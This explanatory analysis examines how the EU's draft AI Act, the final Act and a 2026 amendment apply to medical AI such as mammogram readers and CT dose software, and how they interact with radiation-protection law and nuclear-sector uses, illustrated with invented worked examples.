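Suppose the mammogram reader adjusts its alarm threshold to each hospital's scanners, within limits set in the technical file. After every adjustment, the software must find at least 352 of 400 cancers (88%) in a fixed set of test scans and raise false alarms for no more than 160 of 2,000 healthy women (8%). If it misses either limit, it returns to the previous threshold. At one hospital, the software lowers its threshold, then finds 358 cancers and raises 150 false alarms on the test scans. The change is within the limits in the technical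 file, so the company needs no new assessment.

A plan like this could still be too loose. With 358 of 400 cancers found, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 86.1% to 92.1%, so the true figure may be below 88%. If the software checks itself against the same 400 scans every month, it may also become better at those scans than at new ones. A careful notified body would have asked for a stricter limit, a larger test set or regular replacement of the scans before approving the plan.

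Suppose the company then replaces the neural network with a larger one trained on more scans, a change the technical file did not mention. The company tests both versions on 1,000 women with cancer.

| Women with cancer | Found by the old version | Found by the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 300 with dense breasts | 255 (85%) | 240 (80%) |
| 700 others | 645 (92%) | 690 (99%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 930 (93%) |

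The company has changed the training data, the accuracy and the results for a particular group, all of which the draft regulated. The new version therefore needs a new assessment, even though it finds 30 more cancers in total. Hospitals will miss more cancers while they wait. But without an outside review, the company could release the new version based on the overall figure, and hospitals might not learn that it misses 15 more cancers among women with dense breasts.

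The rule on planned changes in Article 43(4) covered only systems that "continue to learn" after sale. Many companies instead retrain the software themselves and send every hospital the same new version, which is easier to test and control. Read literally, the rule gave these companies no benefit from planning ahead. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification solves this by excluding any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment.

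If a hospital had retrained a product on its own scans and this amounted to a substantial modification, Article 28 would have made the hospital the provider in place of the company. The hospital would then have needed a new assessment, but might not have had the original documentation. In such cases, the 2026 amendment requires the original provider to supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it has ruled out its system being changed into a high-risk one.

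### Products already on sale

Under Article 83, the draft would not have applied to high-risk products already on the market at its start date, unless their design or intended purpose later changed significantly. This would have spared notified bodies a rush of applications for old products. But Article 83 set no date by which most of these products had to comply. A manufacturer could have kept such a product outside the new rules indefinitely by making no significant changes to it, although the MDR would still have applied.

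The Commission also did not say whether the exemption applied to each copy or to the whole model. If a company had sold its mammogram reader to 20 hospitals before the start date, it was unclear whether a twenty-first could buy the same version afterwards. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council settle this in the manufacturer's favour. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before 2 August 2028, it may go on selling that design without further certification. This gives companies a reason to hurry products to market before that date and then avoid changing them.

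Much depends on what counts as a significant change. Manufacturers already face this question under the MDR. According to Team-NB, the term has no formal legal definition there and has led to disputes. The AI Act's preamble treats "significant change" and "substantial modification" as equivalent, so uncertainty about one carries over to the other. Team-NB hopes the Commission will clarify both in its planned guidance on the AI Act.

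### Were notified bodies ready to assess AI?

A notified body would have needed more than its existing MDR or IVDR designation to check the AI requirements. Its national authority would need to have assessed its independence, its integrity and its staff's knowledge of AI (Article 33(4), (9) and (10)). The body would always have needed enough staff with experience of the relevant AI technologies and data. Authorities could hardly have checked for this expertise when they designated bodies before the draft existed, and the Commission did not explain how they should make up for it. They would have had 21 months to do so, because the chapter on notified bodies was to apply three months after the law entered into force and the high-risk rules after 24 months.

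In its 2021 paper, Team-NB described attracting AI experts as the major challenge for manufacturers, regulators and notified bodies. But it opposed any additional accreditation because it thought this would add paperwork without adding expertise, and would reduce the already limited number of notified bodies. It wanted authorities to extend existing designations instead. It also opposed having one body assess the AI and another assess the device, because an AI specialist without medical experience might overlook what the device requires.

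Team-NB's *The designation of notified bodies under the upcoming Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) warned that during a full new designation, there might be no notified body free to approve changes to AI devices already on sale, and that new companies could not enter the market at all. This seems too pessimistic, because Article 43(3) of the draft offered medical notified bodies a route without a full designation, which the paper does not discuss. The paper also argued that these bodies could cover the draft's requirements if they had the resources and qualified staff, but an authority would still have had to check whether they did.

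BSI acknowledged in 2026 that authorities had checked whether MDR notified bodies had staff who could assess medical devices, but not whether those staff could assess AI. It proposed that authorities examine only the additional skills needed for AI, such as the ability to test data sets, and accept earlier findings on independence and integrity. This is a sensible compromise because a body's independence has little to do with the technology it assesses.

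The number of notified bodies is only a rough guide to capacity. BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), a position paper from a German trade association, counted 51 under the MDR, almost all of them authorised for medical software. Antonissen and colleagues had found 173 radiology AI products on sale in March 2023, or three to four per body. But the same bodies assess every other kind of medical device, and the move to the MDR had already strained them. In August 2022 the MDCG published a paper on increasing their capacity and avoiding shortages of devices. Team-NB warned in October 2025 that a lack of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the application of the AI Act. It also asked for rules letting notified bodies recover the cost of extra work on incomplete files.

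Under the 2026 amendment, medical notified bodies may temporarily assess AI under their existing designation if their authority has checked the relevant points, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. They can make a single application under both laws only where the product law provides for one, and BSI pointed out that the MDR does not. Each body must also use a new list of codes to state which types of AI it can assess. To assess the mammogram reader, a body would need the codes for medical devices and for machine learning on images and video.

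It is unclear how long the temporary route lasts. According to the amendment's preamble, notified bodies have this power for 18 months from 27 July 2026, which ends about six months before the rules for medical AI begin. The article contains only the deadline for applications, and it should prevail over the preamble. But if an authority followed the preamble, a body whose application was still pending in August 2028 could not assess medical AI.

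The designation of notified bodies was still at an early stage in 2026. After legislators agreed on the amendment, Team-NB estimated that authorities might be able to start the procedures in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and then assess the products, and Team-NB predicted bottlenecks as the deadline approached. At a conference that RAPS covered, Marco Caproni of the certification company TÜV SÜD said notified bodies were writing internal procedures and training staff while they waited for governments to name the responsible authorities.

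### The missing standards

Medical AI would have needed assessment by a notified body whether or not harmonised standards existed. Without standards, each notified body would have had to decide for itself what "representative" data or "appropriate" accuracy meant, so one body might have accepted a product that another refused. In 2021 Team-NB asked for guidance for each industry, and for harmonised standards or common specifications to make assessments fair and transparent. As with harmonised standards, companies could have departed from common specifications if they showed that their own methods were at least equivalent (Article 41).

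The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards for the AI Act. A 2025 overview prepared for the Council of the EU lists a general framework for trustworthy AI, risk management, quality management and cybersecurity among the subjects. In October 2025 the two organisations changed their procedure to speed up the work. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a standard can skip the final vote if an earlier consultation has a positive outcome. The committee then deals with the remaining comments in the next version, which it begins to prepare right after the standard is published. Manufacturers may therefore have to design products to a text that is already under revision.

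The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. Quality management is the part of the law most familiar to device makers. Because the standard applies to all sectors, it is unlikely to settle how many cancer cases a company needs to test software that reads mammograms. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a published standard accurately reflects the AI Act before submitting it for reference in the *Official Journal*.

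The standards committees' choices will largely determine what counts as enough evidence, so it matters who can follow their work. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports. The 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to request further standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together, but sets no deadline for completing them.

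The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. BSI opposed this because standards are voluntary and nobody can predict when they will be ready. Legislators chose fixed dates, so the rules for medical AI will start on 2 August 2028 even if important standards are still missing. Team-NB expects the delay in standards to make assessments more complex.

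## How did the draft fit with the law that protects patients from radiation?

The draft contained no rules on radiation. It would have covered the AI in CT scanners and radiotherapy machines through the MDR, which requires a notified body to assess such equipment. The Basic Safety Standards Directive, which the Commission had left out of Annex II, would have applied separately. A certificate would have allowed a company to sell software that sets the dose of a scan, but the directive and the national laws implementing it would still have governed whether a hospital should scan a particular patient and how much radiation that patient needed.

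### How device law classes radiation equipment

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), puts equipment that emits ionising radiation for treatment or diagnosis in class IIb, the second-highest class (Annex VIII, Rules 9 and 10). Devices that control or monitor this equipment, or directly influence its performance, are also in class IIb.

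The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance *MDCG 2021-24* (2021), published six months after the draft, gives examples. X-ray machines and CT scanners fall under Rule 10, and linear accelerators, which produce radiotherapy beams, fall under Rule 9. Gamma cameras and PET scanners are one class lower, in IIa, because they emit no radiation themselves but detect it from a radioactive drug inside the patient.

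Under another general rule in the MDR, software that drives a device or influences its use belongs to the same class as the device. According to Sidley's *Software as Medical Device New European Commission Guidance* (2019), a law firm's summary of earlier MDCG guidance, this is the minimum class, and software with a medical purpose of its own may belong to a higher one.

Without these provisions, the draft's high-risk rules might not have covered some of the riskiest software in radiology. Rule 11, the general rule for software, covers programs that inform medical decisions or monitor processes in the body. A program that adjusts the X-ray beam while the patient moves through the scanner does neither. Under Rule 11 alone, it would be "other software" in class I, and so not high-risk, but Rule 10 puts it in class IIb.

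The table applies the rules to five kinds of AI. The classes are probable, since a manufacturer's exact claims could change them.

| What the AI does | Rule that probably applies | Probable class | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the X-ray dose for each CT patient | Rule 10 | IIb | Yes |
| Removes noise from low-dose CT images (sold separately) | Rule 11 | IIa or higher | Yes |
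| Outlines organs for radiotherapy | Rule 11 | IIb or III | Yes |
| Plans the radiotherapy beams | Rule 9, perhaps also Rule 11 | IIb or III | Yes |
| Compiles statistics on past doses | None, or Rule 11 | Not a device, or I | No |

A CT scanner calculates its images from X-ray measurements taken at many angles. Less radiation makes the measurements noisier, and AI can remove noise from the resulting images. The MDCG notes that Rule 10 covers software that controls or monitors the emission of radiation, but not the later processing of the image, so a separate noise-removal program falls under Rule 11. Yet a hospital lowers the dose only because it trusts the program, so one could argue that the program influences the use of the scanner and belongs in class IIb as well. The draft would have treated the program as high-risk in either class.

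If the manufacturer had built the same program into the scanner, the program would have had to qualify as a safety component. It probably would have qualified, even under the narrower definition in the 2026 amendment, because software that smooths a small tumour out of an image endangers the patient.

In radiotherapy, staff first outline the tumour and the organs around it on a scan. Planning software then calculates beams that give the tumour enough radiation while sparing the organs. Outlining software informs a treatment decision, and a bad outline could lead to permanent injury, which suggests class III. Planning software is more closely tied to the treatment machine. Brennan (2019) reports in *Classifying Software Under MDR, IVDR* that the MDCG uses radiotherapy treatment software as an example of software that can directly control a medical device.

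The class of dose-tracking software depends on its purpose. A program that tracks the dose during an X-ray-guided operation and warns the surgeon when it gets high is monitoring a radiation device, so it belongs in class IIb. One that collects dose figures overnight and compares departments probably has no medical purpose under the MDR. The draft would have placed no requirements on the second program, even if a hospital relied on it to meet its duties under radiation law.

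### Justifying each exposure

The Council adopted the European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) in December 2013, and member states had until 6 February 2018 to write it into national law. The *Summary of the European Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2015), a guide for radiology staff, points out that the directive sets minimum rules, so a country may adopt stricter ones.

The directive limits the radiation dose to 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year for most workers and 1 mSv a year for the public. The millisievert is a unit of dose that accounts for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs exposed. Article 5 sets no such limit for patients, because a fixed limit could prevent treatment they need. Their protection depends instead on justification and optimisation.

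Under Article 55, a medical exposure must bring a "sufficient net benefit". Doctors must weigh the benefits to the patient and to society against the harm to the patient, and consider methods that use less radiation or none, such as ultrasound. They must also try to obtain earlier images where practicable, because a recent scan may make a new one unnecessary.

*The concepts of justification and optimisation*, a paper from the EU-funded project PrISMA, describes three levels of justification. The first concerns the use of radiation in medicine as a whole, which the international standards assume is justified. The second concerns a type of procedure with a particular aim, such as CT to look for lung cancer in heavy smokers. At the third level, the referring doctor and the practitioner responsible for the exposure decide whether the procedure is justified for an individual patient. A procedure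 justified for most people with a disease may not be justified for a particular person.

AI can affect the second and third levels. If software made a CT scan useful at a tenth of the old dose, the scan might be justified for patients whose likely benefit was previously too small, and the old high-dose protocol would become harder to justify. Article 19 of the directive requires member states to consider reviewing existing practices when important new evidence appears, which could include evidence about AI.

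The directive also requires member states to justify new types of practice before hospitals adopt them widely, but it is unclear when adding AI makes a practice new. A better noise filter for an existing examination probably wouldn't, but AI that made it reasonable to scan healthy people might. A screening programme needs its own justification from the authority in any case. Specialists were still discussing such questions in October 2026, when the programme for *Artificial Intelligence and Radiological Protection* (2026), an EANM session for nuclear medicine doctors, included a talk on how AI challenges traditional risk-benefit decisions.

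### Keeping the dose low enough, but not too low

Article 56 requires hospitals to keep diagnostic doses as low as reasonably achievable while still obtaining the medical information they need. A blurred image taken at a very low dose does not meet this requirement, because the patient has received radiation and may need a second scan. If a company advertises an 80% lower dose, the hospital also needs to know whether its radiologists can still find the small lesions they are looking for.

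Hospitals compare their doses with diagnostic reference levels, which are typical doses for common examinations of standard-sized patients. These levels are not limits, but a department that consistently exceeds them must investigate and correct the cause without undue delay.

Radiotherapy needs a different rule because its purpose is to damage tissue. Staff must plan the dose to the tumour for each patient, verify that the machine delivers it, and keep the dose to healthy tissue as low as the treatment allows.

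Radiation law already requires automatic control of the dose rate in fluoroscopy equipment, which produces live X-ray video (Article 60). Conventional systems mostly do this with fixed rules that an engineer can check. A system that has learned its settings from thousands of earlier scans might reduce the dose further, but its behaviour with an unusual patient is harder to predict.

### Who answers for the exposure

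Every medical exposure takes place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner, whom the directive defines as a doctor, dentist or other health professional entitled to take that responsibility. This responsibility includes justifying and optimising the exposure and evaluating the result. The practitioner or the hospital may delegate practical work, which expressly includes image processing, but only to individuals entitled to do it. Software can be neither a practitioner nor one of those individuals.

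Article 14 of the draft required only that people be able to supervise the AI. The directive is stricter because it makes a named profession responsible for each exposure, whether or not the software offers good controls. A radiologist may let AI suggest the settings for a scan, but remains responsible if the settings are wrong.

For the medical physics expert, Article 58 sets three levels of involvement:

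- In most radiotherapy, the expert must be closely involved.
- In high-dose imaging, such as many CT scans and procedures under X-ray guidance, the expert must be involved.
- In other radiology, the expert gives advice as appropriate.

Article 83 of the directive makes medical physics experts responsible for dosimetry, the measurement and calculation of dose, where the type of procedure calls for it. They also advise on equipment, help write specifications for new machines, test the machines on arrival, analyse accidents and train staff. The draft did not mention medical physicists, although many of these tasks would have applied to AI that affects the dose. Under the draft, a hospital could have assigned its IT department to monitor such AI.

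Unlike the draft, the directive also has a general rule on training. When hospitals begin to use new techniques, Article 18 requires training in those techniques and in the radiation protection they need.

### Testing the equipment and reporting accidents

Article 60 requires a hospital to test radiological equipment before its first clinical use, regularly afterwards, and after maintenance that could affect its performance. The hospital tests the machine that its patients will use, after installation and with local settings, whereas a notified body might have examined one representative scanner from a product range.

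The directive does not define "medical radiological equipment". AI inside a scanner is part of the equipment, but it is less clear whether a separate program on a hospital server is. It is also unclear whether a software update counts as "maintenance", so the safest approach is to test again after any update that could change the dose or the image.

The usual test object is a phantom, a plastic model containing shapes of known size and density. It works well for measuring dose, but may be a poor test of AI trained on images of real patients. Such software might reproduce every plastic disc perfectly and still blur a faint tumour in a liver. A physicist would also have to test it on patient images with known diagnoses, which takes much more work.

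Article 78 also entitles buyers of medical radiological equipment, such as hospitals, to adequate information on the risk assessment for patients and to the available parts of the clinical evaluation. Hospitals could therefore have asked for evidence about this equipment which the draft did not require manufacturers to give them.

Article 63 applies to "unintended exposures", which differ significantly from what the staff intended. Suppose an AI system misclassifies a small child as an adult and selects three times the proper dose. The hospital must record and analyse the event even if the child shows no injury, and it must also record near misses. If the error is clinically significant, the hospital must make sure that the patient or a representative is told. It must also report the event to the radiation authority if the event meets that authority's definition of significant.

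Under the draft, the hospital would have told the software's provider, who could look for the same fault elsewhere. This would have complemented the radiation report, since the same program might be choosing doses for children in fifty other hospitals. But the draft set up no channel of communication between the authorities that supervise AI products and those that supervise radiation.

### What the omission from Annex II meant

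The directive would have been an odd entry in Annex II, which listed laws on the sale of products. It does not provide for CE marking of medical devices or their assessment by a notified body. Adding it would not have made any more medical AI high-risk, because the draft's two-part test also required an outside assessment of the product.

The omission did not cancel any of the hospital's duties. Under Article 29(2), the draft's obligations for users did not affect their other obligations under EU or national law. The AI Act kept this provision in Article 26(3). Its list of product laws, now Annex I, also omits the directive.

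The draft lacked the links to radiation law that the MDR contains. Article 1(13) of the MDR leaves the directive unaffected, and Annex I requires manufacturers to take it into account when they design devices that emit ionising radiation. These devices must let staff control the amount and quality of the radiation and, in radiotherapy, monitor the delivered dose reliably. The MDR would have supplied the missing link for a scanner with built-in AI.

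The link is weaker for software sold separately. Such software emits no radiation, and the MDR's specific instruction to consider the directive applies only to devices that do. A general provision of the MDR still requires manufacturers to reduce patients' exposure as far as possible. The maker of a separate noise-removal program would have had to manage risks under both the MDR and the draft, but neither expressly required it to consider how hospitals justify scans or compare doses.

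Different departments of the Commission were also responsible for the two fields. The radiation protection unit, whose head, Hübel, gave the presentation *Scene setter and Policy background*, belongs to the energy department, while the draft came from the department for digital policy. This may help explain why the draft did not refer to the directive.

The division between product law and radiation law is reasonable in principle, because a radiologist cannot inspect the training data of every program and a notified body has no way of knowing whether a patient had a similar scan last month. According to PrISMA, hospitals apply justification and optimisation to devices already on the market, and need the manufacturer's information to do so. The instructions for use required by Article 13 of the draft would have given them more of this information. Problems arise when a product's effects appear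 only after many separate medical decisions.

### A lower dose per scan, but more scans

In this invented example, a hospital gives 10,000 patients a year an abdominal CT scan at 8 mSv each. Radiologists see something suspicious in 3% of the patients, who then have a second, more detailed CT scan at 20 mSv. The hospital buys AI that removes noise from the images, which lets the hospital halve the dose of the first scan to 4 mSv.

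The software occasionally turns noise into small spots that look like lesions. Radiologists order more follow-up scans to check these spots, each at the full dose of 20 mSv. The table shows the total dose to all patients for different numbers of follow-up scans.

| | First scans | Follow-up scans | Total dose | Average per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, 3% followed up | 80,000 mSv | 6,000 mSv | 86,000 mSv | 8.6 mSv |
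| With AI, still 3% | 40,000 mSv | 6,000 mSv | 46,000 mSv | 4.6 mSv |
| With AI, 15% | 40,000 mSv | 30,000 mSv | 70,000 mSv | 7.0 mSv |
| With AI, 28% | 40,000 mSv | 56,000 mSv | 96,000 mSv | 9.6 mSv |

If the share of patients who need a follow-up scan rises to 15%, the total dose falls by 19% instead of the 47% the hospital expected. If it rises to 28%, the total dose is 12% higher than before. The point at which the saving disappears is easy to calculate:

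extra follow-up scans per patient = dose saved on the first scan ÷ dose of a follow-up scan = 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2

The AI therefore increases the total dose once it causes more than 20 extra follow-up scans per 100 patients.

Some patients can be harmed even when the total dose falls. If 15% of patients have a follow-up scan, the 8,500 who don't have one receive 4 mSv instead of 8. The 300 who would have had one anyway receive 24 mSv instead of 28. The remaining 1,200 receive 24 mSv instead of 8 because of spots that the software created. They also wait for the result of a scan they did not need.

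Most of the usual checks would miss this. The notified body might have found the false spots if the company had compared radiologists' findings with and without the software, but Article 15 of the draft did not require this. A company that measured only dose and image noise would have had excellent results. The hospital's first scans would also look excellent against the diagnostic reference level, because that level applies to a single examination rather than to the whole of a patient's care.

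The rules on accidents would not help, because a doctor ordered each follow-up scan on purpose. Individual justification would not help much either, because a radiologist who sees a suspicious spot has a good reason to order another scan and cannot tell from one patient that the software is producing too many spots.

Under radiation law, a hospital would find the problem only if someone added up the doses for each patient instead of each scan. Article 56 of the directive makes evaluating patient doses part of optimisation, and Article 58 requires clinical audits, in which staff compare their practice with agreed standards. A medical physics expert who noticed that follow-up scans had risen from 300 to 1,500 a year could trace the increase to the month the hospital installed the software. The hospital would then have to change the settings, retrain its radiologists or stop using the product.

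The provider's monitoring under Article 61 of the draft could have found the same pattern, but only if hospitals had sent the provider data on follow-up scans, because nobody complains about an image with too many spots if each spot looks real.

In radiotherapy, too, an error can pass the technical checks. Suppose AI draws the edge of the spinal cord a few millimetres from its true position. The planning software would then spare the wrong strip of tissue, and the machine would deliver that plan exactly. Article 60 requires new high-energy radiotherapy machines to have a device that verifies key treatment parameters, but the device would not detect this error because the treatment matches the plan. The draft's accuracy requirements would have reduced the number of bad outlines, but a doctor or physicist would still have had to compare each patient's outline with the scan before treatment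 to find the rest.

### What radiation specialists have said

Most of the specialists' statements here appeared after negotiators agreed on the final AI Act in December 2023, so they are not comments on the 2021 wording. One earlier source, a Swedish survey from July 2021, was about the future of a profession, not the draft.

Specialists disagree more about who should apply rules to AI than about whether it needs them. Garni, Mertineit and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Regulatory Needs for Radiation Protection Devices based upon Artificial Intelligence* that a "neutral" authority should set rules, review products and enforce compliance, rather than leaving manufacturers, medical professionals and patients to decide alone how to use AI. They consider self-regulation in a free market ineffective and a risk to patients' radiation safety.

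Such an authority already exists for the use of radiation. Article 76 of the directive requires each member state's radiation authority to be functionally separate from any organisation that promotes or uses radiation. The argument is stronger for product approval, where the manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body. But a public authority that approved every AI product would need the same scarce experts that notified bodies are struggling to hire. It might do more good by collecting dose data from all the hospitals in a country, which no single manufacturer or hospital can do.

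Europe's radiation authorities have begun to work on this together through their network, HERCA, which approved a report on AI in health care in November 2025, more than four years after the draft. HERCA described the report as a first step towards identifying radiation protection issues and giving its members a basis for standards and regulation. At the same meeting, it named AI among the challenges that would shape its new priorities. AI in health care had already been on the agenda in Helsinki that May, according to ASNR's *35th meeting of HERCA Board members* (2025). Radiation authorities inspect hospitals and can order changes, so their interpretation of existing law may affect radiology departments before the high-risk rules for medical AI start.

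Whether the technology is ready depends on more than its accuracy. The International Society of Radiology reports that Karim Lekadir, speaking at an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) technical meeting on AI and radiation protection in medicine in Vienna in April 2026, reviewed AI for justifying CT scans and planning radiotherapy. He found that developers had documented their systems but did little monitoring after installation, and that researchers had studied explanations widely but had not tested them rigorously in clinical practice. He called the lack of research on fairness between groups of patients a critical gap. The draft's rules on data and monitoring were meant to address weaknesses like these, which remained five years after the proposal.

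Chadia Rizk, a radiation protection specialist at the IAEA, stressed "integrated intelligence", the combination of AI with human judgement, according to AI Spectrum India's *IAEA experts highlight need for human oversight in AI driven radiation protection*. The Swiss radiologist Hugues Brat was more specific in AuntMinnieEurope's *Swiss expert advocates regulation for AI in radiation safety*. He sees uses for AI throughout an examination, from choosing the right type of scan to positioning the patient and checking the dose. He wants regulation to define legal responsibility for errors, require quality assurance, and set standards for preserving staff's skills. He also recommends continuous testing on local patients' data, which could reveal the false spots in the example above if it included follow-up scans.

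Much of this work would fall to medical physicists, who did not feel ready for it in 2021. Andersson, Nyholm and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and the medical physics profession*, surveyed 411 people in the Swedish medical physics community and received 163 replies. Of the licensed physicists who answered, 90% expected AI to change their work, and 81% did not see it as a threat to their practice and career. But respondents generally rated their knowledge of AI and their workplaces' preparedness as low. People with no interest in AI may have been less likely to reply, so the profession as a whole may have been less prepared than the survey suggests.

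The IAEA has since written detailed guidance for them. *Clinical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Medical Imaging and Radiotherapy* (2026) covers everything from deciding whether a hospital needs a product to taking it out of service. It recommends that a medical physicist and a specialist doctor lead the team together, and that hospitals introduce AI as rigorously as they would a new CT scanner. The steps include acceptance testing, commissioning (preparing the system for local clinical use) and continuing quality management. The European federations for medical physics and for radiotherapy have endorsed the guidance.

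This approach largely avoids the question of whether separate software counts as "equipment" under the directive, because hospitals that follow the guidance will test it anyway. But the guidance is expert advice and does not bind them. A hospital with too few physicists could buy a certified product, skip the local tests and argue that the directive did not clearly require them, unless national law or its radiation authority required the tests.

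## What did the draft mean for nuclear plants and other radiation work outside medicine?

The draft had no entry for nuclear or radiation safety. None of the product laws listed in Annex II dealt with nuclear installations, and none of the eight areas in Annex III mentioned reactors, radioactive sources or radiation monitoring. Article 2 exempted AI for exclusively military purposes, but it did not exempt AI for civil nuclear energy.

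AI in this field could therefore become high-risk only under entries written for something else, mainly those on energy supply, protective equipment and machinery.

### Electricity and heating

Point 2 of Annex III covered AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Nuclear plants generate electricity, and a few also heat nearby towns. The Commission explained in recital 34 that it included this entry because a failure of such systems could endanger lives on a large scale, a reason that applies at least as much to a reactor as to a gas pipeline.

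The 2021 wording probably included AI that protects a reactor, unless nuclear law prevented this. The electricity entry could be read more narrowly, because the EU's electricity market law defines "supply" as the sale of electricity to customers and treats generation separately. But selling electricity involves hardly any safety components, so on that reading the entry would have covered almost nothing.

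The Commission has since interpreted the matching entry in the AI Act, point 2 of Annex III, differently. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude safety components in nuclear energy production from that entry, although those in the electrical parts of a nuclear plant "could be included". This interpretation relies on the European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022, from which the AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure. The directive's preamble counts the transmission parts of nuclear plants as electricity generation but leaves out the specifically nuclear elements. Because the directive did not exist in April 2021, the guidelines are weak evidence of what the draft meant. The Commission also limits the AI Act's entry to operators that a member state has identified as critical under the directive, a condition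 the draft did not contain.

The guidelines classify AI in cameras, radar and drone controls as high-risk if it directly protects the perimeter of electricity infrastructure. Software that monitors the fence of a gas-fired power station could therefore be high-risk, even though software that helps shut down a reactor is not.

This interpretation may not be final. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The Commission also published them in May 2026, two months before legislators narrowed the meaning of "safety component".

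### Protective equipment and machinery

The clearest case outside medicine was personal protective equipment against radiation. Annex II included Regulation (EU) 2016/425 on personal protective equipment, which puts protection against ionising radiation in category III, for risks that can kill or cause irreversible harm. A notified body must examine category III equipment before sale. An example is a ventilated suit for work in radioactive dust, with AI that adjusts the airflow and warns the wearer when a filter is failing. The draft would have made this AI high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment.

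The Machinery Directive excludes machines designed for nuclear purposes whose failure could release radioactivity, and the EU's law on pressure equipment, also in Annex II, has a similar exclusion. AI in a crane that lifts spent fuel or in a reactor vessel therefore could not have become high-risk through these laws, though AI in an ordinary machine at the same site, such as a robot in the turbine hall, could have.

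Such a machine also had to require an outside assessment, but makers certify most machinery themselves. On the day it published the draft, the European Commission also proposed a new Machinery Regulation that would have required an outside body to assess AI that performs safety functions in machines. When legislators adopted the regulation in 2023, they limited this requirement to safety systems that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. The 2026 amendment changed the regulation again.

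### Five uses

The table shows how the 2021 text applies to five uses of AI. The answers are less certain than those for medical devices, because there is no classification scheme like the MDR's to settle them.

| Use of AI | Closest entry in the draft | High-risk under the draft? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to control a reactor | Annex III, point 2 | Probably | Whether "supply" includes nuclear generation |
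| Predicting maintenance at a nuclear plant | Annex III, point 2 | Only if a missed fault could endanger people | Whether a tool that only gives advice is a safety component |
| Interpreting a worker's dosimeter | Protective equipment | Probably not | Whether an alarm counts as protection |
| Industrial radiography | Machinery | Usually not | Whether the AI controls the radiation or only reads images |
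| Environmental radiation monitoring | None | Usually not | Whether the AI also controls a water supply or sends out emergency crews |

Under the draft's definition, AI that adjusts a reactor's output to follow electricity demand was a safety component because its failure could endanger people, even though its purpose is efficiency. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to gas appliances such as household boilers. AI that makes them burn more efficiently counts as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide.

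For critical infrastructure, the European Commission is stricter about what qualifies. The AI must itself perform a protective function, and the assessment should consider any backup system that could prevent the harm. Reactors have independent shutdown systems, so very little AI in reactor control would qualify under this approach, even if point 2 covered nuclear generation.

A backup reduces the risk from an AI's failure only if it works when the AI does not. In an invented example, the AI fails dangerously on one in 100 occasions when the plant needs it, and the backup on one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together once in a million occasions. But if the two share a temperature sensor, and one in 20 of the AI's failures also disables the backup, they fail together about once in 2,000 occasions, 500 times as often. The company that sells the AI may not know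 which figure applies to a particular plant.

**Predictive maintenance.** The El-Peacetolero research team has built a hand-held device that shines light on the plastic in cables, joints and pipes. AI compares the reflected light with that of known materials, and the device assesses how far the plastic has aged. The European Commission's *From protecting patients to predicting disasters* reports that without the device, engineers have to drill out a sample and may wait weeks for a laboratory's answer, while one extra day of shutdown can cost €1 million. But if the device wrongly passes the insulation on an emergency pump's cable, the pump may not start in an accident.

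The draft may not have covered such a tool, which is not part of the plant and does not control anything. Under the Commission's 2026 guidelines for infrastructure, detecting worn parts is a safety function if neglecting the repair could directly lead to physical harm. Yet the guidelines exclude a tool that predicts maintenance on gas pipelines, because the pipeline's safety systems work without it. The 2021 text is probably best read as treating a tool that decided which safety equipment went uninspected as high-risk, but not one that scheduled turbine repairs.

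A dosimeter records how much radiation a worker receives but does not block any, and electronic models sound an alarm above a set level. The EU directive on the use of protective equipment at work excludes portable devices that detect and signal risks. Regulation 2016/425 does not expressly exclude them, but it covers only equipment designed to protect the wearer, and a dosimeter does that indirectly at most. If a manufacturer built the alarm into a protective suit and sold them as one product, the AI behind the alarm would probably have been high-risk.

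Software that uses the readings might have qualified as high-risk under a different provision, point 4 of Annex III, which covered AI that allocates tasks to employees. Nuclear plants spread work in high-dose areas among their staff so that nobody exceeds the annual limit. Under the draft, a program that assigned this work would have been high-risk as employment software. The final AI Act covers task allocation only when it is based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics, and it is debatable whether a dose record counts as any of these.

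In industrial radiography, inspectors use X-rays or a gamma source to look for cracks in welds. AI that reads these images does much the same job as software that reads mammograms, but the draft would have left it outside the high-risk group, even if a missed crack could cause an explosion. This is because it has no medical purpose and is not a component of the pipe it examines.

AI that switches off an X-ray tube when someone enters the exposure area has an obvious safety function, but its legal status would have depended on the equipment around it. A motorised crawler that carries the tube through a pipeline is a machine, unlike a fixed tube without moving parts. The crawler's AI would have been high-risk only if machinery law required an outside assessment.

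Environmental monitoring networks continuously measure radiation in the air, and AI can help to tell a leak from the harmless rise that follows rain. A network of 1,000 detectors that report every hour produces 8.76 million readings a year, so even one false alarm per 100,000 readings means about 88 false alarms a year. The draft would not have required the provider to measure or disclose the false alarm rate.

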